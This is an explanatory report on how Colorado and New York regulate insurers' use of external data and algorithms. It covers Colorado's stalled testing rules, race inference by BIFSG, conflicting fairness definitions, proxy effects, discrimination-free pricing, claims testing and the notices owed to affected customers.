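| Group B | 20% | $1,350 | 80% | $825 | $880 | $930 |

Low-score drivers still cost $1,200 on average and high-score drivers $800, which is what the insurer charges them, so it can defend its prices under the traditional standard. But drivers in group A now pay $50 more on average than they cost, and drivers in group B pay $50 less. The groups' average premiums differ by $160, while their average costs differ by only $60. On the most natural reading of Colorado's definition, the insurer would have to justify the remaining $100.

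The definition does not settle whether $100 is too much. A negative outcome may be a sum of money or a number of denials, while a correlation is a number between −1 and 1, so one cannot literally exceed the other. Someone has to turn the definition into a measurement and choose a limit. For claims tools, someone also has to choose what to compare the outcome with. If a fraud score flags group A twice as often as group B, the useful comparison is with the amount of fraud in each group, and the cost of insuring them is a poor guide to that.

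The statute requires the commissioner to write rules, for each type of insurance, on how an insurer can demonstrate "to the extent practicable" that it has tested for unfair discrimination. Under the statute, insurers need not ask customers for their race or any other protected trait, so most tests must rely on estimates of those traits.

### Regulation 10-1-1

The Colorado Division of Insurance started with life underwriting and held its first public meeting in February 2022, according to the Division's *You’re Invited*. It adopted Regulation 10-1-1, on governance and risk management, on September 21, 2023, as Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) reports. That version took effect in November 2023 and applied only to life insurers. On August 20, 2025, the Division extended the regulation to private passenger auto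 insurers and health plans, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, in effect since October 15, 2025, requires an insurer's board of directors or a board committee to oversee how the company uses external data and the models that rely on it. Senior managers set the strategy. A group from departments such as legal, actuarial, data science and customer service must govern the data and models, and the company must review the whole framework every year.

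The insurer must also keep an inventory of every external data source and every model that uses one, listing their versions, purposes and outputs, and must explain any material change. These records could help an investigator find out which version of a model priced a policy two years ago. The insurer's monitoring must account for model drift.

An insurer remains responsible for meeting these requirements when it buys data or a model from a vendor. It must document how it chooses and oversees vendors, and it must produce any documents the Division needs. The vendor may send those documents directly to the Division, so the vendor does not have to reveal its methods to the insurer.

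The insurer needs a complaints process that gives customers the information "necessary to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision based on external data. The proposed amendment apparently also included duties on justifying adverse decisions and correcting information, which the American Academy of Actuaries (2025) commented on in June 2025. Neither duty is in the final text.

The Academy also objected to the draft's definition of an adverse decision, which depended on whether a customer received the most favorable treatment. Under that definition, a life insurance applicant who waited longer but got a better price might have counted as harmed. The Division dropped the definition but kept the term, so insurers now have to work out for themselves which decisions trigger the duty.

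Health insurers have an extra obligation. When an insurer uses external data, or a model that uses such data, in a decision to deny or modify care before or during treatment, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be "ultimately responsible" for the decision. The Academy asked the Division to delete this clause because it seemed to shift responsibility away from the insurer, but the Division kept it.

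For health insurers, the regulation does not count medical records as external data, so the clause does not apply to a tool that reads only a patient's chart. It also does not apply to reviews after treatment. The regulation does not specify what the provider must read before taking responsibility.

The reports follow two schedules:

| Duty | Life insurers | Auto and health insurers |
|---|---|---|
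| Progress report | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
| First annual compliance report | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| All governance documents available to the Division on request | From December 1, 2024 | From July 1, 2026 |

An annual report can be at most ten pages long, including an executive summary, and must address 13 components of the framework. That leaves less than a page for each component, so a large insurer can't describe its models in much detail. An officer must attest that the company complies, or the company must file a corrective action plan. Insurers that use no external data file an attestation instead.

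Regulation 10-1-1 does not cover home insurers, although the statute applies to them. A home insurer that prices by credit score therefore has no duty under the regulation to keep an inventory or file a report. It may also be exempt from the human review duty in SB 26-189.

### A duty to test without a test

The regulation requires each insurer to describe the quantitative testing it has done "pursuant to requirements established by the Division", but the Colorado Division of Insurance has not established any. Its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, published in late September 2023 for life underwriting, would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, compare approvals and premiums between groups, and investigate large differences. The first results would have been due on April 1, 2024.

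The Colorado Division of Insurance issued Bulletin B-10.004 on October 18, 2024, telling life insurers that they could leave testing out of their annual reports. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), dated October 22, 2025, limited this waiver to the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025 and told life insurers to expect to include testing after that.

The Division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, and removed the deadline. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, auto and health insurers, and lasts for each line of insurance until the Division adopts a testing regulation for that line. There is no public sign that the Division had adopted one for any line by early December 2026. Life insurers' third annual reports were due on December 1, and again did not have to describe testing.

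The waiver also affects insurers' other obligations. The regulation requires insurers to remedy unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". Without those requirements, an insurer can argue that this duty never arises. An officer can also truthfully attest that the company complies even if nobody has compared its prices by race.

Even the planned testing would cover only part of the law. The statute protects nine classes, but the regulation's framework targets racial discrimination. An insurer could therefore meet all the framework's requirements without checking how its models treat disabled customers.

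An insurer can test voluntarily, but the law gives it a reason to hesitate. Documents in the Division's possession are confidential, and private plaintiffs can't use them in court. It is less clear whether the insurer's own copies are protected. An insurer that finds a racial gap may therefore create evidence against itself, a risk it avoids by not testing.

The commissioner may still be able to act without a testing rule. The general ban does not mention rules, and the statute's definition of unfair discrimination, which includes the use of external data, applies to it. An insurer would reply that this reading makes the separate data ban pointless, since the legislature chose to make that ban depend on rules. The commissioner's reading fits the wording better, but a court might be reluctant to punish a company for exceeding a limit that the state never set.

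### Why the testing rule has taken so long

The parties' public comments mostly concern how to design a test, and they suggest why agreement has been slow.

Consumer advocates expected a demanding law. When the bill passed, the Consumer Federation of America's *Colorado Bill to Address Discriminatory Insurance Pricing Heads to Governor Polis's Desk* (2021) described it as requiring insurers to demonstrate that their pricing, claims handling and fraud investigations do not unfairly discriminate. The statute requires insurers to prove only that they have tested for such discrimination, as far as practicable. In a July statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2021), Chuck Bell of Consumer Reports argued that credit scores and job titles penalize drivers for their economic status instead of measuring how safely they drive. These statements predate the delay and do not explain it, but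 they show that advocates wanted the test to determine which rating factors insurers could use. A strict test could end the use of some profitable ones.

Commissioner Michael Conway recalled in an interview with Ross (2026), in *NAIC summer 2026*, that insurers resisted the bill at first. After the Division proposed a test, the American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version in June 2024. The Division held a meeting on the industry's draft that September, nearly a year after publishing its own. The method would determine which of the insurers' data sources failed, so they had good reason to negotiate over it. They also had little reason to hurry, because they lose nothing under the waiver.

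The American Academy of Actuaries supports the law's aim but has raised technical problems. In September 2024, it agreed with other participants that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test in life insurance because many factors outside the models affect them (American Academy of Actuaries, 2024). It also warned that companies with few Colorado policies may have too little data, and that methods of inferring race have flaws. Small samples are a serious problem. If a life insurer has 200 Colorado applicants and ten are Black, one decision changes the approval rate for Black applicants by ten percentage points.

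Auto insurance is harder to test. Work on an auto test had not started by November 2023, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado gears up to add AI regulations for health insurance*. By spring 2025 the Division had drafted a data call, a standard request for company records, to help it design the test. The template covered premiums, claims, rating factors, vehicle values and details of credit-based scores.

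The American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) explains why these records are difficult to use. Analysts cannot use premiums to assess unfair discrimination unless they match them to losses. But a six-month policy sold on July 1 covers accidents that happen months after a data call ending on July 31, and some injury claims take years to settle. The Academy therefore wanted the Division to collect premiums separately for each type of coverage, as it already planned to do for claims.

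Companies also express the same price in different ways. One insurer might start from $1,000 and multiply by 0.8 for drivers who own a home. Another might start from $800 and multiply by 1.25 for drivers who do not. Both charge homeowners $800 and everyone else $1,000, but the first insurer's factor looks like a 20% discount and the second's like a 25% surcharge. The Academy suggested that the Division might have to read each company's filed rating plan or contact the company. It also proposed collecting each customer's latitude and longitude so analysts could add census data. No results of the data call appear to be public.

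These difficulties justify a careful rule, but they explain the slow progress in auto insurance better than in life insurance. For life insurance, the Division has had a complete draft since 2023 and could have exempted companies with small samples, run the test for a year without penalties and revised it afterward. The harder problem is probably the statute's undefined limit. Setting it requires deciding how much more a protected group may pay because an insurer uses a particular data source, and that decision can't be made with better data alone.

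### What has changed for insurers and customers

The law has changed insurers' paperwork. Companies in three lines of insurance must know which external data they use, assign named roles to the people responsible for it and document their compliance. These requirements may have led some companies to drop a weak data source or question a vendor. Regulators can also see more than before, because the statute explicitly empowers them to examine any insurer's use of these models.

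The law is also the basis for insurers' exemption from SB 26-189. Conway told Ross that insurers were "exceptionally happy" to have the 2021 law when the attorney general sought broad authority over AI. Consumer advocates had welcomed the law as a burden on insurers, but it has spared insurers a second regulator even though its central test does not exist yet.

It is unknown whether customers pay fairer prices. The statute required the Division to report to legislators each year on any rate changes that resulted from the law, but that requirement expired on July 1, 2025, three and a half months before the regulation began to apply to auto and health insurers. Progress reports are hard to compare, even for the Division, because it let auto insurers choose their own format, according to AAIS's *Colorado Issues Bulletin Regarding Reports for Auto Insurers Using ECDIS* (2025).

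Enforcement is also hard to judge from outside. The Division can impose civil penalties, order a company to stop a practice, or suspend or revoke its license. It is unclear whether the Division has done any of this for a breach of Regulation 10-1-1. Customers cannot obtain the insurers' filings through an open-records request, and the commissioner generally needs an insurer's written consent to publish them.

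The commissioner can, however, publish aggregated data without anyone's consent, such as how many insurers attested to compliance, how many filed corrective action plans, which kinds of external data insurers use and how many have tested for racial differences on their own. The Division could compile most of that from reports it already receives and ask insurers for the rest.

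## Statistical tests for unfair discrimination

An insurer needs to know its customers' race to compare prices by race, but most insurers do not record it. Some laws restrict asking about race, and many customers would be wary of answering on an application. Analysts therefore infer race from other data, and errors in these inferences carry over into every comparison they make.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

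The usual method is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts from the surname, because census tables give the racial makeup of people with each common surname. It then adjusts that estimate for the person's first name and home area. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, an application of Bayes' rule:

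P(group | surname, first name, area) = P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(area | group) ÷ (the sum of this product over all groups)

P(area | group) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area, so it is usually a tiny number. Here is an invented case with two groups:

| | P(group given surname) | P(first name given group) | P(area given group) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
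| Group A | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.00000014 | 0.28 |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.00000036 | 0.72 |

The products add up to 0.0000005, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The surname alone suggests group A. But the first name is twice as common in group B, and members of group B are three times as likely to live in the area, which is enough to reverse the estimate.

The formula assumes that surnames, first names and home areas are unrelated within a group. That is not quite true, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The analyst must also decide whether to count this customer as a member of group B, or as 0.28 of a person in group A and 0.72 in group B. The American Academy of Actuaries warned Colorado in 2023 that this choice, and the choice between 2010 and 2020 census data, could change whether an insurer appears to discriminate.

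Federal lending regulators used an earlier version without first names. They relied on it in a 2013 case in which Ally Bank had to pay $80 million over the pricing of car loans, and Republican staff of a House committee later called the method "junk science". According to Milliman's *Protecting consumers* (2024), Colorado's insurance division proposed tests only for race and ethnicity because a method exists for inferring them from common data. Disability is hard to infer from names and addresses.

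### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Xin and colleagues checked BIFSG against the self-reported race of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, giving each voter the label with the highest probability. The method was right for 81% of them overall, but its accuracy varied widely between groups. These percentages follow from the paper's counts:

| Group | Members the method labeled correctly | People with this label who belong to the group |
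|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |

The two columns measure different things, and an insurer that quotes only the second makes the method look better for Black and Asian customers than it is. The method labeled about a third of the Black voters, some 140,000 people, as "White".

Errors in the group labels shrink the measured price gap if they are unrelated to price. Suppose that members of group A pay $1,040 on average and members of group B pay $880. Of the customers labeled A, 74% belong to A, and of those labeled B, 86% belong to B. The average premium is then 0.74 × $1,040 + 0.26 × $880 = $998 for customers labeled A, and 0.86 × $880 + 0.14 × $1,040 = $902 for those labeled B. The measured gap is therefore $96, while the actual gap is $160.

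But the errors are usually related to price, because both BIFSG and insurers use the address. BIFSG is more likely to label a white driver Black if she lives in a mostly Black neighborhood, and if premiums there are high, her premium raises the Black average. In the North Carolina data, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by self-reported race. Labeling errors unrelated to price would have cut the measured gap to $1.71. With the labels BIFSG assigned, the gap was $3.42, so the neighborhood effect more than offset the reduction. For Hispanic voters, the gap shrank slightly, from $3.55 by self-reported race to $3.32 with BIFSG.

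The study probably overstates the neighborhood effect. The researchers had no data on individual premiums, so they gave each voter the average quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit, which vary within a neighborhood. Even so, an insurer that knows only the inferred labels cannot tell whether the gap it measures is too large or too small.

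A trusted third party could instead hold the demographic data and run the comparison without showing the insurer anyone's race, an approach Xin and colleagues take from British government work. This arrangement would remove the labeling errors for customers who agreed to give the information, although those customers might not be typical.

### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

The most detailed test any US insurance regulator has put forward is Colorado's 2023 draft for life underwriting, which the state has never adopted. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* sets out these steps for an insurer that uses outside data:

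1. **Infer race.** The insurer uses BIFSG to sort applicants into four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white.
2. **Compare approvals.** It fits a logistic regression, a model that estimates how the chance of approval varies with several factors at once. The factors are inferred race and, if the insurer wishes, policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. **Compare premiums.** It fits a linear regression with the same factors to the premium per $1,000 of coverage.
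4. **Apply two thresholds.** A difference from white applicants counts only if it is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. (If there were no real difference, chance would produce one this large less than 5% of the time.) It must also be large enough, which means at least five percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium.
5. **Test individual variables.** If a difference passes both thresholds, the insurer fits two more regressions with every underwriting variable, one without race and one with it. If the coefficient of any outside variable differs between the two, the draft deems that variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem.

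Suppose the average premium is $2 per $1,000 of coverage, so a $500,000 policy costs $1,000 a year. The insurer would have to investigate if Black customers with otherwise similar policies paid at least $50 more.

The size threshold is sensible because in a large company even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Small companies can pass despite larger gaps because they have too few applicants for the gaps to be significant. If an insurer approves 90% of 100 white applicants and 83% of 100 Black applicants, the margin of error on the seven-point gap is about nine points, so the insurer passes. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the margin is about three points and the insurer fails. Wrong labels also make the test easier to pass. If they shrink gaps as much as in the example above, a real difference of seven points shows up as about four.

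The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that the optional controls leave out health. Life insurers turn down more people with serious heart disease, so a group with more heart disease will have a lower approval rate even if the outside data had no effect. The first comparison can therefore raise false alarms, and the follow-up can't reliably clear the insurer because it sets no minimum for how much a coefficient must change. The Academy objected that coefficients often change when an analyst adds any variable to a regression, because the regression estimates them all together. Read literally, the draft would fail a variable whose coefficient moved from 0.5000 to 0.5001.

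Xin and colleagues report that the rival draft from the American Council of Life Insurers allows more choice of outcomes, control variables and inference methods, and compares groups after controlling for the model's own output. With that control, the test would miss unfairness in the model itself and detect only disparities that arise later, such as when an underwriter overrides scores unevenly. For example, if an insurer charges every low-score driver $1,200 and every high-score driver $800, no gap between racial groups can remain after controlling for the score, however unfair the score is.

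Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, suggest a better way to handle uncertainty, which is to require the insurer to show that the gap lies within the permitted range. With a limit of 5%, a measured gap of 9% with a margin of error of two percentage points fails. A gap of 3% passes if the margin is one point, but if the margin is four points the result is "insufficient information", because the true gap could be as high as 7%. An insurer with that last result would pass under Colorado's draft, but under Huang and Hooker's rule it would have to collect more data, which gives small companies a reason to pool their records.

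They also found an error in how analysts usually calculate the margin of error. The standard formula treats the scatter around a regression line as chance. But a pricing algorithm gives the same customer the same price every time, so the scatter comes from the regression being simpler than the algorithm. When they applied a corrected formula to 34 Illinois auto insurers, the standard error (the basis of the margin) ranged from 31% smaller to 78% larger than the usual one.

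### New York's search for alternatives

New York's Department of Financial Services took a looser approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued on July 11, 2024, which sets out what it expects of insurers that use outside data or AI in underwriting and pricing. Insurers need not collect additional data on race to test for unfair discrimination, and they can infer race by any accepted statistical method.

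According to Gaul and Potesky's *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (2024), an insurer that finds its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class must look for a legitimate rationale for the difference. If it has none, it should change the model. If it has one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. The insurer should document that search and repeat it at least once a year, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024).

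Suppose an auto insurer uses customers' occupations, and its most expensive fifth of drivers costs 4.2 times as much as its cheapest fifth. Without occupation, the ratio falls to 4.1, but the part of the racial premium gap that costs do not explain falls from $90 to $40. Colorado's follow-up would consider only whether the coefficient for occupation changed. In New York, the insurer has to consider whether the model without occupation is good enough, which is a much better question. But the insurer largely answers it for itself, and can always say that it needs the small gain in accuracy.

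Consumer Reports' *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular* (2024) welcomed the draft version of the approach and argued that machine learning makes improvements possible. A team can train hundreds of versions of a model, many of them about equally accurate, and compare their racial gaps. An insurer that has done this can no longer claim it knew of no alternative.

New York sets no single passing threshold for discrimination tests. Its January 2024 proposal listed several measures, including the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If the rates are 72% and 90%, the ratio is 0.80, the conventional warning level in US employment law. Huang and Hooker point out that the proposal let insurers decide whether to compare raw or risk-adjusted outcomes. That choice can determine the result, because the two comparisons rest on different ideas of fairness.

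### Definitions of fairness that conflict

The equal outcomes test requires each group to pay the same on average. Equal outcomes given risk requires people with the same legitimate risk factors to pay the same, regardless of group. Calibration by group requires each group's premiums to match its costs, and stricter versions require this at every price level. An insurer generally cannot satisfy all three tests when groups differ in measured losses.

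Return to the credit-score example, in which low-score drivers cost $1,200 a year and high-score drivers cost $800. In group A 60% of drivers have low scores, and in group B 20% do. The groups are the same size, and their average costs are $1,040 and $880. The insurer needs $960 per driver to break even, and could raise it in three ways:

| Pricing | Group A pays | Group B pays | Equal outcomes | Equal given risk | Calibrated by group |
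|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By credit score | $1,040 | $880 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $960 for everyone | $960 | $960 | Yes | Yes | No |
| By score, minus $80 for A, plus $80 for B | $960 | $960 | Yes | No | No |

Charging everyone $960 satisfies the first two definitions only because it ignores risk. High-score drivers would pay $160 more than they cost to insure, and a rival insurer could attract them with a lower price. The third method sets prices explicitly by group, which civil rights law would make very hard to defend.

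The second and third definitions can also conflict. In the earlier variation, a low score predicted cost less well in group A, whose drivers paid $1,040 but cost the insurer $990. Drivers with the same score still paid the same price, so the insurer met the second definition and failed the third. If the score were its only risk factor, the insurer would have to charge drivers with the same score differently because of their group to calibrate its prices. A better risk factor could reduce the conflict, if the insurer can find one.

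The choice among these definitions depends on who should bear the cost of differences in risk, which calculation alone cannot settle. Colorado's statute comes closest to calibration by group, since its standard is whether a negative outcome exceeds what losses and costs justify. The state's draft test, with its optional controls, is closer to equal outcomes given risk. An insurer could therefore pass the draft test and still violate the statute, or fail the test and still comply with the statute.

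Huang and Hooker applied the second definition to quotes that ProPublica collected in 2017 from 34 Illinois auto insurers in 923 ZIP codes. The quotes were all for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. She would pay an average of $482 in ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white, about 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere, although claims costs were only about 12% higher. After the researchers adjusted for claims costs and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago, every insurer still charged more in the minority areas, by $34 to $158 a year. These differences all exceeded a limit of 5% of the average premium, or $18.51.

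Because the driver never changed, the difference comes from how insurers price locations, not from her credit or driving record. But the measure of risk was crude because it pooled claims from all insurers for 2012 to 2014, and the industry objected that it does not reflect any one company's losses. Several of the 34 companies are also sister companies with nearly identical prices, so the results are not fully independent. A regulator could ask each company for its own losses by ZIP code, and the results justify doing so, but they don't prove that any one company discriminates.

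### Why deleting race does not remove it

These insurers may all have set their prices without using race. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) explains that ignoring a protected trait does not solve the problem if other variables are correlated with it, because a model can infer the trait from them. The model does this by fitting the data, without being told to. A variable that stands in for a protected trait is called a proxy.

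In this invented case, members of group A cost $200 more to insure than members of group B wherever they live, perhaps because they have longer commutes, which the insurer does not record. Living in ZIP code 1 adds $100 to anyone's cost. The groups are equally large, but 80% of the people in ZIP code 1 belong to group A, and 80% of those in ZIP code 2 belong to group B.

| | ZIP code 1 | ZIP code 2 | Difference |
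|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, group A | $1,100 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Expected cost, group B | $900 | $800 | $100 |
| Price from a model that sees only ZIP codes | $1,060 | $840 | $220 |

The model was not given anyone's group, yet it charges $220 more in ZIP code 1, where location itself adds only $100 to the insurer's costs. The other $120 is the effect of group membership, for which ZIP code acts as a proxy. A member of group B who lives in ZIP code 1 costs the insurer $900 and pays $1,060.

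Removing the ZIP code would not necessarily help, because the model might recover much of the same information from the customer's shopping habits, car and occupation. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) warns of this problem in machine-learning models generally. Removing the ZIP code would also lose the $100 that reflects real risk.

Comparing two regressions can expose a proxy. If an analyst uses ZIP codes alone to explain the claims costs in this example, the coefficient for ZIP code 1 is $220. If she adds group membership, it drops to $100, and the $120 difference measures the proxy effect. Colorado's follow-up uses the same idea but with premiums and approvals as the outcome instead of claims costs, so it can miss a proxy. The premiums here depend only on the ZIP code, so adding group membership to a regression that explains them leaves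 the coefficient at $220, and the proxy goes undetected. If a premium coefficient does shift, it is probably because the regression is too simple to reproduce the insurer's formula. The Federal Trade Commission avoided this problem in a 2007 study of credit scores by comparing regressions that explained claims costs.

Analysts also have to judge whether a shift is larger than chance would produce. The two coefficients come from the same prices and tend to move together, so the difference between them is much less uncertain than either one. The usual calculation overstates that uncertainty because it treats the coefficients as if they came from unrelated data. When Huang and Hooker corrected for this in the Illinois data, the uncertainty fell by 92% on average. The number of insurers with a statistically significant shift rose from none to all 34, and for 16 of them the shift also exceeded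 10%, a minimum the researchers chose.

This strongly demonstrates that the standard calculation can miss proxies, but it does not show that the 16 insurers use one. The only variable available for the test was the state's figure for claims costs in each ZIP code, which the insurers may not have used. A regulator with the insurers' full lists of rating factors could run the test properly.

### Discrimination-free pricing

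Once an insurer has found a proxy, it can try to remove the proxy effect without discarding the variable. The actuarial researchers Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich proposed a method they call discrimination-free pricing, which *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) also uses. The formula is

price(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d), added up over all groups d

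Here x is the permitted facts about a customer, such as her ZIP code, and μ(x, d) is the expected cost of a customer with those facts who belongs to group d. P*(d) is a fixed weight for each group, usually its share of all customers. A model without group data in effect weights each group by its share among customers with the same x. In ZIP code 1 it gives group A a weight of 80%, which is how group membership affects the price. The new formula gives group A the same weight in every ZIP code.

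In the example, each group makes up half the customers. The price in ZIP code 1 becomes 0.5 × $1,100 + 0.5 × $900 = $1,000, and in ZIP code 2 it becomes 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $800 = $900. The difference is now $100, which is the amount location adds to costs.

| | Group A pays | Group B pays | Gap | Average distance between price and expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP codes only | $1,016 | $884 | $132 | $64 |
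| Discrimination-free | $980 | $920 | $60 | $100 |
| Expected cost | $1,080 | $820 | $260 | – |

The method cuts the gap by more than half but reduces accuracy. Outcomes remain unequal because more members of group A live in the more expensive ZIP code. Calibration by group also gets worse, since group A now pays $100 less than it costs, compared with $64 less before. So "discrimination-free" means only that the amount charged for a permitted variable no longer includes the effect of a forbidden one.

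In practice, the size of the trade-off depends on how strongly the permitted variables correlate with group membership and how much costs differ between groups. Both the correlation and the cost difference are deliberately large in this example. If the two ZIP codes had the same mix of people, the method would have no effect.

The first of two practical obstacles is that the insurer has to know customers' groups to estimate μ(x, d), even though it does not use them to set any individual's price. A rule that forbids insurers to collect data on race therefore makes it harder to remove the influence of race from prices. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* addresses this problem with statistical methods for data altered to protect privacy.

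The second obstacle is the market. Customers in ZIP code 2 now pay $900 instead of $840, so a competitor that still uses the old model can take them away. The insurer may also adjust its final prices based on how likely customers are to shop around. Huang and Hooker cite research showing that customers' responses and such adjustments can undo the fairness of the underlying cost model. For the method to work, a regulator would have to apply it to all insurers and check the prices customers actually pay.

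### Claims need different tests

Most of these tests concern approvals and premiums, although Colorado's statute also covers claims. An insurer can charge a customer a fair premium and still treat her unfairly when she files a claim. Black homeowners allege unfair treatment of their claims in *Huskey v. State Farm*.

A test that compares premiums with recorded losses can hide underpaid claims. Suppose group A's valid claims average $1,000 a year per customer, but the insurer pays only $900 and records that amount as its loss. A pricing model built on those records charges $900, so premiums match recorded losses even though customers in group A get 10% less than their policies promise.

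Average time to close a claim can be a misleading measure of delay because it leaves out claims that are still open. Suppose an insurer has closed 80 of 100 claims from group A and 98 of 100 from group B, taking an average of 20 days in both groups. The averages are the same, although 20 customers in group A are still waiting, compared with two in group B. Analysts should instead compare the share of similar claims still open after set periods, such as 30 and 60 days.

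Requests for documents can lead customers to give up on a claim without any formal denial. An insurer could count the requests per claim for losses of the same type and size. It should also count abandoned claims, which its denial rate leaves out.

Fraud-detection software harms honest customers when it flags their claims as suspicious. Suppose each group files 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent. The software flags 100 claims in group A and 50 in group B, and catches 15 frauds in each. It has wrongly flagged 85 of the 980 honest claims in group A (8.7%) and 35 of the 980 in group B (3.6%), so an honest claim from group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. To estimate these rates, the insurer must also investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to find out how many are fraudulent.

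Payments are hard to compare directly because homes and cars differ in value, so it is better to compare each payment with an independent estimate of the damage. If the insurer pays 95% of the estimate on average in one group and 88% in the other, the gap needs an explanation. The comparison should include denied claims as payments of zero, or an insurer could improve its figures by denying the claims it would otherwise underpay.

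The choice of control variables matters as much here as in pricing. Flagged claims take longer, so an analyst who compares flagged claims only with each other will miss the delay caused by flagging some groups more often than others. The analyst should control for facts that existed before the insurer acted, such as the type of loss, the policy and the storm that caused the damage.

### The actuarial objection to outcome tests

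Actuaries object that a difference in premiums does not by itself show whether pricing is fair. Premiums are supposed to follow expected losses and expenses, which is why the American Academy of Actuaries wanted Colorado to match premiums to losses. If group A costs $160 more to insure, a test that flags a $160 gap in premiums treats ordinary insurance pricing as unfair. Tests can also cause harm if companies expect to fail them. Huang and Hooker cite studies in which firms facing requirements for equal outcomes invested less in accurate models, including where accuracy would have helped most.

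Supporters of outcome tests reply that a gap is only the start of an inquiry. Consumer Reports noted that New York's steps generally follow the long-standing test for disparate impact in employment, housing and credit. Under that test, a company can defend a policy that produces a gap by showing that the policy serves a legitimate need. The company then loses only if a less discriminatory policy would serve that need as well. Accurate prediction can be a defense, but it is not enough when another model predicts just as well with a smaller gap.

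The actuaries are right about raw premium gaps, and their objection is a valid criticism of Colorado's draft, which compares life premiums without controlling for health. It is a much weaker argument against testing in general. In the Illinois data, the gap remained after the researchers controlled for losses, although they measured losses only roughly. The objection also implies that insurers should compare premiums with losses separately for each racial group, which is close to what Colorado's statute describes. This is practical in auto insurance, where claims are frequent. In life insurance, it could take decades for enough customers to die, so approvals and premiums, with better controls, may be the only outcomes a regulator can test in time to help anyone.

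Matching losses by group requires data on customers' race, which insurers often lack. The Academy suggested that auto insurers that already infer customers' race could include it in the records they send to Colorado. It recommended making that field optional because few companies were likely to have the information and some might hesitate to share it.

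## Explaining an adverse decision to the person affected

Discrimination tests compare groups, so they can't catch a mistake in one customer's file. The customer often can, because she knows where she lives, what condition her roof is in and what her doctor found. But the insurer first has to tell her enough about the decision.

An insurer can tell the person affected that it used AI, why the decision came out as it did, and what could change it. It can disclose any of these without the others. If Dana's car insurance costs more at renewal, the insurer could tell her that software set the price without explaining why it rose. It could also name her credit record as the reason without telling her how much a better one would save her.

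### What US notices must contain

In underwriting and pricing, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the main federal notice. An insurer must send the notice if it refuses or ends coverage or raises the price even partly because of a consumer report, which may cover credit history, driving record or medical conditions. The insurer must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the customer that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute errors in it. If the insurer used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

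The insurer does not have to give its own reasons. In an example from the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, an insurer denies a driver its standard rates partly because of a poor credit history but mainly because of limited driving experience. The insurer must give the driver the notice because the credit report played some part, but the notice need not mention driving experience.

The duty to give notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act has gaps. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a new customer's price counts as an increase requiring notice only if it is higher than the insurer would have charged without considering her credit. The act's rule on data from outside sources other than consumer reporting agencies covers credit decisions, not insurance. An insurer that judges a roof from a satellite image may therefore owe no notice, unless the image's supplier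 counts as a consumer reporting agency. Many states require more when credit data is involved. Their laws follow a model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators that requires insurers to name up to four main factors behind a decision.

When an employer's health plan denies a claim, ERISA requires it to give the patient "specific reasons" in language the patient can understand, according to the Department of Labor. If the plan relied on an internal rule or guideline, the notice must include it or offer a free copy. Under the department's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs*, a plan can't meet this requirement by writing that it "may have" relied on a rule. It must also disclose a rule that a vendor considers proprietary, though not the data behind it. A partial payment counts as a denial, so the plan must explain it too, and the patient can check whether the plan applied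 the right deductible.

A list of accepted billing codes, like the one in Cigna's PxDx, is probably a rule that an employer's plan would have to disclose. A statistical model is a harder case because the plan might disclose the cutoff score without explaining how the model produced the patient's score.

The Affordable Care Act extends similar rights to people who buy their own policies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), patients can also review their claim file, and before making its final internal decision, the insurer must give them any new evidence it "considered, relied upon, or generated." Read literally, this includes a score or summary that software produces during the appeal.

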